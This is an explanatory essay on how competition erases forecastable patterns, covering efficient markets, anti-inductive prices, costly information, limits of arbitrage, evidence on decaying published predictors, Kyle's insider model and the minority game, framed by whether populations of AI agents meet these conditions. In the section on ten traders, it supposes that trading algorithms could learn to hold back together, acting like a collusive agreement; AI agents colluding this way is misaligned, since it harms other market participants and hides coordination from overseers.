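# When competition makes behaviour unpredictable, and whether populations of AI agents meet the conditions

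## What does competition erase when it makes a market unpredictable?

According to the efficient market hypothesis in financial economics, prices in a heavily traded market, such as the market for a large company's shares, already reflect the available information, so nobody can profit from that information after paying the costs of trading. The usual explanation is competition. Traders look for patterns that forecast prices, and their trades on those patterns move prices until the patterns disappear. Something similar could happen outside finance wherever rivals gain by forecasting one another, and programs built on artificial intelligence (AI) are one place to look for it.

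Suppose a share costs 100 on Monday morning, and everyone learns that it will rise to 110 on Tuesday. Buyers rush in, because anyone who pays less than 110 stands to gain, and holders, who have heard the same news, have no reason to sell for less. The price therefore reaches 110 on Monday and stays there on Tuesday. The forecast that the share would cost 110 on Tuesday was right, but the forecast that it would rise by 10 on Tuesday was wrong, because people believed it and bought on Monday.

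In general, if prices already reflect the available forecasts, nobody can use the same information to forecast their next change. The economist Paul Samuelson's classic *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015) starts from a general model of random price change and deduces that the next period's change has an expected gain of zero and is uncorrelated with earlier changes. It then allows for a constant average percentage gain per period.

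Let V be what the share will finally be worth, and suppose today's price is the best estimate of V from today's information, P₁ = E(V | I₁), where E means the average over everything that might happen. Tomorrow's price is the best estimate from tomorrow's information, P₂ = E(V | I₂), which includes everything people know today. Averaged over what might turn up overnight, tomorrow's estimate equals today's, E(P₂ | I₁) = P₁, because anyone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it now.

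A Reserve Bank of Australia survey, *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), concluded that asset prices approximately follow random walks, meaning that past changes don't help forecast the next one. The exceptions it lists are a slight tendency for share returns over a day, a week or a month to continue in the same direction, and fragile evidence that prices drift back towards an earlier level over three to five years. Such small regularities can survive in an efficient market if trading on them costs more than it earns.

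### Predictable to whom?

That result depends heavily on the words "from the same information". An executive who knows of an unannounced merger can forecast the share price very well, while the public cannot. Economists define market efficiency relative to a set of information. Franzoni (2025), in lecture notes on market efficiency, quotes a 1992 definition by the economist Burton Malkiel, under which a market is efficient with respect to a set of information if revealing that information to everyone would leave prices unchanged. A market may therefore be efficient with respect to one set of information but not another.

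Computing power matters in the same way, because two people can hold identical records of past prices and only one may be able to compute the pattern in them. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, therefore proposed to call a market efficient with respect to given resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy using those resources can earn a substantial profit. On this definition, a market can be efficient for a day-trader and inefficient for a hedge fund with better computers. They also let a strategy with a small memory trade first, which reshaped the prices, and then brought in a strategy with a larger memory. For some starting markets, the second strategy earned more than it could have if the first had never traded, or if another large-memory strategy had reshaped the prices instead. So competition among weak forecasters can remove the patterns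 they can see and create new ones that a stronger forecaster can exploit. The result proves that this can happen in model markets, but it doesn't estimate how often it happens in real ones.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require, can be used to study how hard the search for patterns can get. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) considers only the information in past prices and argues that markets are efficient exactly when computers can quickly solve every problem whose solution they can quickly check (P = NP). Most computer scientists expect that they cannot, which on this argument means that markets are inefficient. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) also starts from computational difficulty but reaches the opposite conclusion. It offers a proof that deciding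 whether a market in one given state will reach another is, in the general case, PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. By the standard conjecture, the computing needed grows exponentially with the size of the input. The paper concludes that traders therefore cannot extract the information from past prices, so the market is efficient in practice.

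The disagreement is mostly about what "efficient" means. The 2010 paper examines whether exploitable patterns remain in the price record, while the 2026 paper examines whether any trader could use them. Results like these also describe the hardest cases, and ordinary trading may be much easier.

Predictability, then, is how much better than chance a given observer, with given information and computing power, can forecast an outcome. This idea applies to agents as well as prices. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI and mathematics, defines an agent as efficient relative to you if it never makes an error that you can systematically predict. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary person because it makes no mistake that the person could recognise.

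### An action, a total and a profit

A forecaster studying a crowd of traders or programs might want to predict what one of them will do, what they will do in total (how many buy, how much they order, which way the crowd goes), or how much profit is still left in a price. People often use "unpredictable" without distinguishing between these, although each can be easy to predict when the others are hard.

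Competition can erase the profit from predicting what index funds will buy without making their buying less predictable. An index fund promises its investors that it will hold the shares on a published list in the published proportions. Suppose the publisher announces on Monday that a company will join the list on Friday and make up 0.5% of it. Anyone can then calculate that a fund with $2 billion will buy $10 million of that company's shares at the end of the week, and can add up the purchases of all the funds that follow the list. Traders who do this buy early, which raises the price. By Friday, a newcomer who buys on the same forecast gains nothing, but the funds still buy as predictably as before, at the higher price.

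Competition has therefore erased the profit but has not changed the action or the total. The funds have still paid for being predictable, and the early traders have collected that money.

The total can also be far easier to forecast than its parts. If 10,000 drivers each toss a fair coin to choose between two roads, nobody can predict which road a particular driver will take, but the number on each road will be within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. This calculation depends on the tosses being independent. If all the drivers follow one traffic report instead, the average on each road over many days may still be 5,000, while the count on any single day is close to 0 or 10,000.

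A skilled player's actions can still be predictable. Arbital's examples include perfect tic-tac-toe players, who make no errors for anyone to exploit. If such a player always picks the same move in the same position, their play is completely predictable. By contrast, an amateur cannot predict the chess program's next move but can predict with near certainty that it will win.

### "Anti-inductive"

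Induction, the expectation that past regularities will continue, works well for falling apples. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), an AI researcher and essayist, argued in *Markets are Anti-Inductive* that it fails for prices. He gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that has come up heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a run of trials, puts the chance of a tenth head at ten in eleven. In finance, Yudkowsky writes, if everyone else saw the nine heads too, the odds are probably back to even. He adds in a postscript that the coin is a humorous exaggeration, with heads standing for an above-market return.

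His slogan for the process is "Whatever is believed in, stops being real." He says, without citing data, that the Dow Jones index once moved in a regular way between Friday and Monday, and that the effect went away after someone published it. He extends the argument beyond simple trends. Suppose two shares have tended to move in opposite directions, so that holding both is unusually safe. Hedge funds borrow money to buy both, and both rise together. When the prices eventually slip, the funds that came late have to sell to repay their loans, and both fall together, so the trade has destroyed the opposite movement it relied on.

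Timmermann and Granger (2002) observed in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* that stable patterns are unlikely to last because they "self-destruct when discovered by a large number of investors". This makes the efficient market hypothesis awkward to test, since the data keep changing as traders learn from them.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to how widely it applied its description, and they were right on the main points. One commenter took the coin literally. Traders' beliefs do not alter a coin's bias, so the tenth toss still has a ten-in-eleven chance of heads. Competition sets the price of a contract paying $1 on heads, which should be about 91 cents. If the coin lands heads, Laplace's rule raises the price of the same bet on the next toss to 11/12, or 92 cents; if it lands tails, the price drops to 10/12, or 83 cents. Weighted by their chances, these prices average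 10/11, the starting price, so the expected change in price is zero even though the toss itself is predictable.

A price with zero expected change can still be much more likely to rise than to fall. Another reader imagined a share at $100 with a 99% chance of reaching $101 tomorrow. If the price is right, the share must also have a 1% chance of falling to about $1. A forecaster could correctly predict the direction of that share on 99 days out of 100 and still make no money.

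A later comment pointed out that a pattern disappears only if somebody can profit by trading against it. Everybody knows that two classes of Google shares move together, but knowing this gives no one a reason to trade in a way that separates their prices. The approximate frequency of crashes might also persist even if everybody knew it. "Anti-inductive" therefore fits heavily traded markets in which someone can profitably trade against the pattern, and even there it describes only the pattern's last stage. Another reader noted that traders who spot a trend early and buy can strengthen it.

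It is less clear whether trading can also change the events that a price is meant to predict. In his February 2009 essay, published during a financial crisis, Yudkowsky suggested that when investors rush to buy pools of mortgages because the defaults seem unrelated, the defaults become more related. One reader replied that the defaults had been related from the start and the models were simply bad. Another pointed out that investors' belief could still do damage, because companies and people who lose money on the pools have their own mortgages to pay and employ others who do. The defaults may have been related from the start and also become more so because of the trading.

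The word "anti-inductive" has since spread well beyond finance. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), which reads aloud the essays of the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, applies it to anything that "fights back against your attempts to understand it". A commenter under the original essay had already extended the idea partway, arguing that a rival who learns can notice and drop its own regularities as fast as you can notice and exploit them. Any contest against a good learner should therefore look anti-inductive, and the outcome depends on who learns faster. The example was bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic. If that is right, capable AI agents should be hard to predict whenever they compete, in their actions as well as in the resulting prices.

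### Matching pennies

In game theory, matching pennies is a simple contest in which the action itself becomes unpredictable. Two players show heads or tails at the same moment. The Matcher wins a point if the coins agree, and the Mismatcher wins it if they differ. The table lists the Matcher's gain first.

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
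| Matcher shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. An opponent who knows a player's fixed choice can win every round, so a sensible player uses a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the Mismatcher shows heads 60% of the time. A Matcher who always shows heads then wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, for an average gain of 0.2 points a round. The Mismatcher is exploitable, which means that an opponent who knows its habits can earn more than it could against best play. If the Mismatcher shows heads 50% of the time, the Matcher averages zero whatever it does. When both play 50:50, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

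Poker bluffs work on the same principle. If a player never bluffs, opponents fold to every bet, so a bluff becomes profitable. But if the player always bluffs, opponents call every time. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay calculated that betting half the pot on a worthless hand is profitable if the bluff succeeds more than a third of the time, because it wins one pot when the opponent folds and loses half a pot otherwise.

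Competition makes a different quantity unpredictable here than it does in a share price. If a player picks heads or tails truly at random with equal probability, nobody can forecast the next pick better than chance, whatever information or computing power they have. The total is still easy to forecast, at about 500 heads in 1,000 rounds.

### Programs in the players' seats

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to assign probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. A language-model agent is a program that takes actions by querying such a model. Typically, the program writes the current situation into a prompt, the model returns text, and the program reads an action from that text, such as "heads" or an order to buy ten shares. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Many such agents in one setting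 form a population, whether they run on the same model or different ones.

Whether others can reliably predict these agents has practical consequences. A seller's agent that always gives way on the third offer will lose money to every buyer who has noticed. When agents' interests agree, being predictable is useful. Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor each need to forecast which way the other will turn, and randomising would cause collisions. Sometimes the outcome of a choice depends directly on a forecast of the chooser. In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a visible thousand dollars behind.

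## What must be true before a forecastable pattern is competed away?

The share that everyone knew would rise from 100 to 110 stopped being predictable because people looked for news, traded on it and moved the price. Each of these steps depends on a condition, and the pattern survives if any step fails. Economists usually discuss the first four conditions in the table and assume the other two without saying so.

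| Condition | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| A correct forecast pays money | Nobody spends time or money looking for the pattern |
| Many competitors look for it | Whoever finds it can use it slowly and keep it |
| Acting on the forecast is cheap | People see the pattern but leave it alone |
| One side's gain is another's loss | Nobody wants to push against the pattern |
| Competitors do not all make the same mistake | Nobody sees the pattern that the shared mistake produces |
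| Acting on the forecast moves the thing forecast | People act, but the pattern stays as it was |

If only one trader knows a pattern, that trader can buy a little at a time, so the price barely moves and the profit lasts. When interests agree, as with the two delivery robots in a corridor, nobody gains by making another's forecast wrong.

If every grain trader uses a weather model that underestimates rain in March, the price will be wrong in the same direction every March, and no trader will bet against it. Economic models usually exclude such cases by assuming rational expectations, which means that traders have learned how prices actually relate to payoffs.

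Acting on a forecast may also have no effect on what was forecast, as with the coin whose bias no trader could alter. A farmer who covers crops against a frost does not make the next frost harder to forecast.

### The forecast has to pay

If finding a pattern costs money, competition cannot remove the pattern completely. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) starts from a contradiction. If prices reflected everything that research could discover, people who paid for research would do no better than people who only looked at prices, so they would stop paying. But if nobody paid for research, prices would reflect none of its findings, and research would become profitable again.

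The model contains one risky asset, which pays u = θ + ε at the end of a period. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. All traders dislike risk to the same degree, a. Leaving interest aside, a trader who knows θ buys (θ − P) / (a × Var(ε)) units at price P, where Var(ε) is the variance of ε, a measure of its uncertainty. Good news about θ therefore leads informed traders to buy more, which raises the price.

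Everyone else tries to infer θ from the price, but they can't do so exactly because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price might mean either good news or a small supply. If a share λ of traders has paid to learn θ, the others can infer at most θ minus (a × Var(ε) / λ) times the surprise in supply. As λ grows, this error shrinks, and so does the advantage of having paid.

The number of informed traders stops changing when both groups expect to be equally well off. Grossman and Stiglitz show that this happens when

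e^(ac) × √( Var(u | θ) / Var(u | P) ) = 1.

The fraction compares a trader's uncertainty about the payoff after learning θ with their uncertainty after seeing only the price. If information costs anything, e^(ac) is greater than 1, so the fraction must be less than 1. Traders who rely on the price must therefore remain somewhat worse informed than those who learn θ.

To see how much worse, let n be Var(θ) / Var(ε), which measures how good the purchased information is, and let ρ² be the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals. The condition then becomes

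1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

Suppose that a = 1, c = 0.05 and both variances are 1. The right-hand side is then e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105, so the price does not reflect 10.5% of the variation in θ. If the cost of information, c, falls to 0.005, the unreflected share falls to about 1%, and it reaches zero only when information is free.

The number of informed traders is a poor guide to how much predictability remains. In the same example, with c = 0.05, about 29% of traders pay for θ if the supply of the asset has a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 58% pay if it is 0.2. The price reveals 89.5% in both cases. A more erratic supply hides informed traders better, which makes information more valuable, so more people buy it until their trading exactly offsets the added noise. With no randomness in supply, the model has no equilibrium, because any informed trader's knowledge would pass straight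 into the price.

Grossman and Stiglitz could calculate all this only for a particular form of risk aversion and normally distributed variables, and they say they could not prove their conjectures in general. The exact cancellation probably depends on those choices. The underlying argument needs much weaker assumptions. People who pay to search for patterns must earn something for it, and they can earn it only from patterns not yet reflected in prices.

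A predictable profit can also fail to attract competitors because it compensates them for risk. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) quotes the economist John Cochrane on this point. Suppose some shares earn more on average because they do badly in recessions, when people can least afford losses. Investors could all know about the higher return and still leave their holdings unchanged, so the forecast of higher returns would stay correct. Competition therefore removes a pattern only if acting on the forecast pays more than enough to make up for the risk.

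### Acting on the forecast has to be cheap

Suppose a pattern earns 0.50% a month for the first trader who uses it. Every $100 million that follows reduces the return by 0.10 percentage points, and trading costs 0.20% a month. Money will flow in until $300 million is invested in it. A statistician with the price records could still detect the remaining 0.20%, but nobody could profit from it. If the cost of trading falls to 0.05%, another $150 million will come in and the return will fall to 0.05%.

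Besides commissions, traders need enough money to keep a trade open until prices move as they expect. In textbooks, arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is more expensive, needs no money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of a contract to deliver German government bonds that costs DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. If the two contracts are identical, their prices must eventually meet, so a trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt, putting down deposits totalling DM6,500. If both prices move to DM242,500, the trader collects DM5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the trader must hand over DM5,000 immediately, and one who doesn't have the money must close the trade at a loss.

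Most traders who do this for a living use other people's money, which makes the problem worse. Their clients often can't judge the strategy and see only that it has lost money. They may reasonably conclude that the trader is less able than they thought and withdraw their money just when the opportunity has improved.

Shleifer and Vishny illustrate this with one unit of an asset that will certainly be worth 1 in the end. Noise traders, whose orders carry no information about the asset's value, have become too pessimistic and will spend only 0.7 on it. Professional traders, who know the true value, spend all of their 0.2, so the price is 0.9. Then the noise traders become more pessimistic and will spend only 0.6. If the professionals still had 0.2, the price would be 0.8. But they have lost money on what they hold, and their clients withdraw enough that the funds shrink by 12% in total for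 every 10% lost. The price falls to about 0.764 and the funds to about 0.164.

At a price of 0.9, buying and waiting would earn 11%, and at 0.764 it would earn 31%. The professionals nevertheless sell some of the asset, reducing their holding from about 0.222 units to 0.214. Everyone who could correct the price knows it is too low, and it is certain to rise. The pattern grows anyway because the people able to act on it are running out of money.

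Professionals who expect this may hold back from the start. In the same example, if the chance of deeper pessimism exceeds 35%, they keep some cash in reserve, which leaves the first price further below 1. Shleifer and Vishny also report that this happened with American commercial bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many funds that specialised in cheap shares bought them as they fell, lost most of the money they managed when the shares kept falling, and had to sell, which pushed prices down further. Bank shares then recovered strongly, but many of these funds had already closed.

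By their argument, patterns whose profits arrive late and irregularly should last. Shares that are cheap relative to figures in the company's accounts (value shares) had historically earned more than expensive ones, but over any one year a portfolio of value shares had only about a 60% chance of beating the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its chances were much better over five years, but a trader whose clients leave after one bad year may not be able to hold the shares that long.

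Traders can prepare for withdrawals, which weakens the argument. In *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, Hombert and Thesmar model traders who choose how to fund themselves before they enter the market. Some always secure funding, and those with stable funding should recover more strongly after poor results. Shleifer and Vishny had considered contracts that stop clients from leaving, and thought them uncommon because clients don't want to get stuck with a bad manager.

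### What happened to 97 published patterns

McLean and Pontiff tested whether patterns in share prices shrink after people learn about them, using 97 predictors from 80 academic studies. Each predictor was a characteristic of companies, such as their size or how fast their shares had recently risen, that had forecast which shares would do better in the following month. For most predictors, McLean and Pontiff calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if their price falls.

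They then divided each predictor's history into three periods.

| Period | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| The years that the original study examined | 0.582% |
| After those years, but before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

The middle period, between the end of the original data and publication, lasted 56 months on average and lets us separate two explanations for lower returns. Researchers who test many characteristics will find some that predicted returns only by luck, and those returns should fall as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has published. If traders learn from the published paper and act on it, returns should fall again after it appears.

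McLean and Pontiff estimated that predictors' returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication, than in the original sample. They treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, since some traders probably saw early drafts. That leaves at least 32 percentage points of the decline to be explained by trading by people who had learned of the pattern. They also rejected the hypothesis that returns disappeared entirely. These returns are before trading costs, so an investor would have kept less than the remaining 0.264% a month.

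Other changes suggest that traders had begun using the predictors. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares selected using a predictor, and short sellers concentrated more on those predicted to do worse. Returns from a published predictor also became more correlated with returns from other published predictors, and less correlated with returns from predictors not yet published. This would be expected if the same funds were trading on the published predictors together.

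Returns also stayed higher where a predictor cost more to exploit, because the shares it picked out were hard to trade or their prices swung for reasons specific to one company. Shleifer and Vishny expected such company-specific risk to deter specialised traders.

The decline was slow. Returns did not fall in the first year after the original data ended, and they fell no further in the first two years after publication. In the third and fourth years after publication, they were more than 0.40 percentage points a month below their original level. McLean and Pontiff warn against reading much into single years, but a pattern that takes years to fade gives early users time to profit.

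The size of the fall in returns depends on which predictors are in the sample. In McLean and Pontiff's May 2013 draft, which used 82 predictors, the estimated fall was about 10% before publication and 35% after it.

### Did publication cause the fall?

McLean told Fortune (2012) that investors read the paper and trade on the strategy, which moves prices towards what the companies are worth and makes the strategy less profitable. Later researchers mostly accept that returns fell by about half, but they disagree about how much of the fall happened because the original returns were partly luck, and whether publication caused much of the rest.

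*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) suggests that patterns fade because their early success was partly luck. It examined 72 known patterns and measured each by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by how much the return varies. The year of publication explained 30% of the differences in how far the ratios fell, and the fall was 5 percentage points larger for each later year. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a pattern explained little more. The paper's explanation is that newer patterns were more complicated and more likely to fit accidents in old data, although it describes some of this evidence as only suggestive. Competition could also explain the effect of publication year, since trading became cheaper and funds became more numerous over the same decades.

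Luck alone does not easily explain the timing of the decline in returns. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that average returns fell gradually, by about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten, whereas the return on a pattern that never existed should drop within months of the end of the original data. The paper attributes about half of the fall at three years to luck and the selection of lucky results. The rest of the 50% fall, about 38 percentage points, is a real decline in what investors could expect to earn.

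A real decline in predictability need not come from publication. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared published predictors with patterns found without theory. They combined about 240 items from company accounts into 29,000 ratios and changes. For each of 173 published predictors, they picked the ratios and changes that had forecast returns over the years the original study covered, with a t-statistic above 2, a conventional threshold for results unlikely to arise by chance. They then followed both groups after those years.

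Published predictors kept 52% of their original return, and the ratios found by mechanical search kept 50%. Returns in the two groups also fell at similar speeds. Publication therefore cannot be the main reason for the decline unless a journal article affects patterns well beyond the predictor it describes. It may do so, because the best ratios concerned the same things as the published research, such as investment and share issues. Traders who acted on a published predictor may therefore also have reduced the returns on related unpublished patterns.

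Their most useful evidence on timing comes from the ratios that worked best between 1963 and 1980. Returns from the best of these did not fall on average from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they were typically 20% to 50% of their pre-1981 level. If the patterns had been accidents in the data, they would have disappeared in 1981. Instead, they remained available in company accounts for over two decades before weakening. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers point to the spread of the internet and to learning from academic work as explanations for the decline in this period. This timing fits the conditions about many competitors and cheap action better than it fits any single publication date. McLean and Pontiff checked for a general decline by comparing predictors with one another within the same month, and still found a 53% fall after publication. Publication therefore probably hastened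 the decay of some patterns, even if others would have decayed anyway.

The same researchers sorted the published predictors by the explanation given in the original papers, which attributed only 20% of them to risk and 61% to mispricing. By Cochrane's argument, the predictors attributed to risk should have held up best, but they did slightly worse than their mechanical counterparts. Either those predictors reflected mispricing rather than risk, or the risks changed.

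These studies all concern which shares do better than others. Forecasts of whether the whole market will rise seem to offer even less to exploit. UCLA Anderson Review describes a retest in which the best and most consistent variable, fourth-quarter growth in consumer spending, beat simply holding shares in three of four trading strategies, and only marginally.

### Forecasting methods that wear out

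Competition can make a method for finding patterns stop working, just as it can eliminate a single pattern. Suppose a trader tests a new method on the past ten years of prices and finds that it would have made money every year. Almost nobody was using the method then, so the test shows how it performs without rivals using it. If the method is good, others will adopt it, and their trades will change the prices it has to forecast.

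Timmermann and Granger (International Journal of Forecasting, 2004) point out that a test of market efficiency has to establish whether somebody could have profited at the time, with the information and methods then available. They therefore define efficiency relative to a particular time, a set of information and the available forecasting models. A market may be efficient in one decade, become inefficient when somebody invents a better method, and become efficient again once everyone has it.

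Chen and colleagues found a long run of successes in old company accounts by searching tens of thousands of ratios in hindsight. Few traders in 1980 are likely to have had both the data and the computing power to run that search. Whether the market of 1980 was inefficient on this definition depends on whether anyone could have found the patterns then.

In UC San Diego's *Getting an Edge in today’s Financial Markets is Possible*, Timmermann says that some parts of the market remain predictable, but that the advantage of finding them is short-lived because everybody is looking. How long it lasts depends on how quickly rivals notice the pattern and how much money they can commit before the return no longer covers the cost of trading. A trader with an excellent ten-year record therefore has to work out how much of it came before rivals began using the same pattern.

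## How many competitors does it take, and how different must they be?

A trader can use a pattern slowly only if no rival knows it. The standard model of how much each extra rival matters comes from Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In its simplest version, trading happens once. One trader, the insider, knows exactly what a share will be worth, and noise traders place random orders. Dealers see only the sum of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that sum. The insider makes money because dealers cannot tell informed orders from random ones, but each share the insider buys adds to the sum and raises the price.

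### Ten traders with one secret

Suppose the dealers' first estimate of the share's value is $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' orders sum to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The insider knows that the share will be worth $110. Let λ be the amount by which the dealers raise the price for each extra share in the total order. If the insider buys x shares, the expected price is 100 + λx and the expected profit is (10 − λx)x. Expected profit is largest when λx = 5, whatever λ is, so the insider buys enough to move the price halfway to $110 on average. Kyle proves that the price then contains half of the private information, meaning that the variance of the dealers' beliefs about the share's value falls by half.

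If the noise traders' orders double in size, the insider's order doubles too and the insider earns twice as much, but the price still reveals half of the insider's information. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, more informed trading similarly offsets the added noise.

Kyle's proof extends easily to N traders who all know the secret. Let d be the gap between the true value and the dealers' first estimate, and suppose each informed trader buys βd shares, for some number β. A trader who considers buying x shares instead expects the other N − 1 to push the price up by λ(N − 1)βd, which leaves an expected profit of

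(d − λ(N − 1)βd − λx) × x.

The best x is d(1 − λ(N − 1)β) / 2λ. Every informed trader faces the same problem, so this must equal βd, and rearranging gives

λβ = 1 / (N + 1).

Together, the N traders buy Nβd shares and move the price by λNβd, which is N/(N + 1) of the gap. When a price is the best available estimate of a value, the fraction of the value's variance that it explains equals the fraction of any gap that it closes on average, so N/(N + 1) also measures the information revealed. The table continues the example of a share worth $110.

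| Traders who know the secret | Shares each one buys | Average price | Information revealed | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $105.00 | 50% | $5,000 |
| 2 | 707 | $106.67 | 67% | $2,357 |
| 10 | 316 | $109.09 | 91% | $287 |
| 99 | 101 | $109.90 | 99% | $10 |

The first few rivals have most of the effect. A lone insider holds back because each extra share raises the price of all the others they buy. Each of ten insiders considers the price of their own shares but ignores how their buying raises the price for the other nine, so together they buy more than three times as much as a lone insider would.

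All of this disappears if the ten traders act as one. Suppose they agree to split the lone insider's order of 1,000 shares and buy 100 each. The price goes to $105 and reveals half the information, and each trader expects to make $500 instead of $287. An agreement among people is fragile, because a member who broke it would do best by buying 550 shares, for an expected profit of about $1,500. That incentive doesn't arise when one owner controls all ten trading programs. Trading algorithms that learned to hold back together would have the same effect as an agreement. The N in the formula is therefore the number of separate decisions, which can be much smaller than the number of accounts.

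This example assumed that the secret was free. If learning it costs $500, the seventh trader would expect to earn only $472 from it, so six traders buy it and the price reveals 86% of it. If it costs $50, 33 traders buy it and the price reveals 97%. In both cases the price reveals only part of the secret, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

### When the traders know different things

Traders rarely know a value exactly. Suppose they all see the same estimate, with an error whose variance equals the variance of the value itself. Competition then moves the price towards what that estimate implies, including the error. Ten traders reveal 45% of what there is to know about the value, half the 91% they would reveal if they knew it exactly, and no number of traders can reveal more than 50%.

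If each trader's error is independent of the others', the same derivation gives N/(N + 3) instead. The share revealed is 77% with ten traders and approaches 100% as more join, because the errors cancel in the total that the dealers see. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) extends Kyle's one-round model to almost any pattern of correlation between the traders' pieces of information.

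Different information has a drawback when trading lasts for many rounds, because it changes how quickly each trader wants to act. Kyle found that a lone insider buys gradually. As the time between rounds shrinks to nothing, information enters the price at a constant rate, and the price reflects all of it by the close. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) puts several insiders with the same secret into that market. In the same limit, the price reveals everything immediately, since nobody gains by waiting while a rival trades on the same fact. According to *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009), traders who dislike risk reveal their information even faster, because they want to buy before later price movements can hurt them.

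Vives also describes a 1996 model by Foster and Viswanathan in which insiders have different information. In their simulated examples, the less alike the traders' information was, the less the price revealed. A trader who buys heavily gives more away to the other insiders than to the dealers, because the other insiders can combine the order total with what they already know. So although insiders with more varied information could reveal more as a group, each has more reason to wait for another to trade first. A later analysis that Vives cites found that, after a certain date, the price would be more informative with a single insider than with several competing ones.

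Traders may also buy or sell to insure themselves against a risk they already carry. Lee and Kyle (2017), in *Information and Competition with Speculation and Hedging*, modelled traders who trade both for profit and for insurance, and found that the market cannot be fully efficient and perfectly competitive at the same time, even with infinitely many traders. The limit in the table, where 99 traders reveal 99%, relies on informed traders who only want to profit from the secret.

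### The bar that nobody should expect to be full

In Kyle's model, the share will be worth $110 whatever anyone does. In other contests there is no such outside fact, and each competitor needs to forecast what the others will do. The economist Brian Arthur built an example around El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, N people decide separately whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than a certain fraction of them turn up. They know only how many came in past weeks.

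A forecast of the attendance can't be right if everybody shares it, because people stay home when they expect a full bar and go when they expect an empty one. In Arthur's simulations, each person had a fixed handful of forecasting rules and followed whichever had worked best so far. Moro recounts in *The Minority Game* that attendance kept fluctuating around the comfortable level. The long-run average was therefore easy to forecast.

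In 1997, the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned this into the minority game, a simpler contest that can be studied mathematically. It is an anti-coordination game, in which each player does best by choosing what most others do not. In every round, each of N agents, where N is odd, picks side A or side B, and the smaller side wins. The agents are very simple programs, and the rules are as follows.

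1. Everyone sees which side won in each of the last m rounds. There are P = 2^m possible patterns, so if m = 2, the four patterns are AA, AB, BA and BB.
2. Before the game starts, each agent receives a few strategy tables at random, usually two. A table names one side for every pattern.
3. After each round, every table that named the winning side gains a point, whether or not the agent used it, and every table that named the losing side loses one.
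4. In the next round, the agent follows its table with the most points and tosses a coin if they are level.

| Last two winning sides | An agent's first table | The same agent's second table |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | B | A |
| A, B | A | A |
| B, A | B | B |
| B, B | A | B |

This agent can adapt only after AA or BB. After AB, both its tables pick A and the rules don't let it write a third, so it will always pick A, however badly that turns out.

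### P, N and the point where public history stops helping

H measures whether past winners help to forecast the next one. Each round scores +1 if A wins and −1 if B wins. For each of the P patterns, we take the average score in the rounds that followed it and square it, so that a tendency towards either side counts. H is the mean of these squares. If A wins 60% of the time after AA, and each side wins half the time after the other three patterns, the averages are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, so H = 0.04 / 4 = 0.01. An outsider who always bet on A after AA would win 60% of those bets. When H = 0, no such bet exists after any pattern. Some versions of H also include the size of the winning margin, but H is still zero only when nothing in the pattern helps.

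The agents tend to reduce H without trying to. If A often wins after AA, tables that give A after AA gain points and agents switch to them. More agents then choose A after AA, so A wins less often. A's advantage disappears if enough agents can switch.

Simulations showed that the number of agents needed depends on P/N, the number of patterns per agent. With two tables per agent, H is positive when P/N is large and falls to zero as agents join. A calculation for very large games, reviewed by Moro, puts the change at P/N = 0.3374, below which H is zero.

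*On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* (Galla and De Martino, 2007) explains the threshold by counting. H is zero only if the outcomes balance after each of the P patterns separately, which sets P conditions. The agents can meet these conditions only by switching tables, and many stop switching because one of their tables keeps outscoring the other. Balance becomes possible when the number of agents who still switch reaches P. At the threshold, this means that about 34% of the agents still switch.

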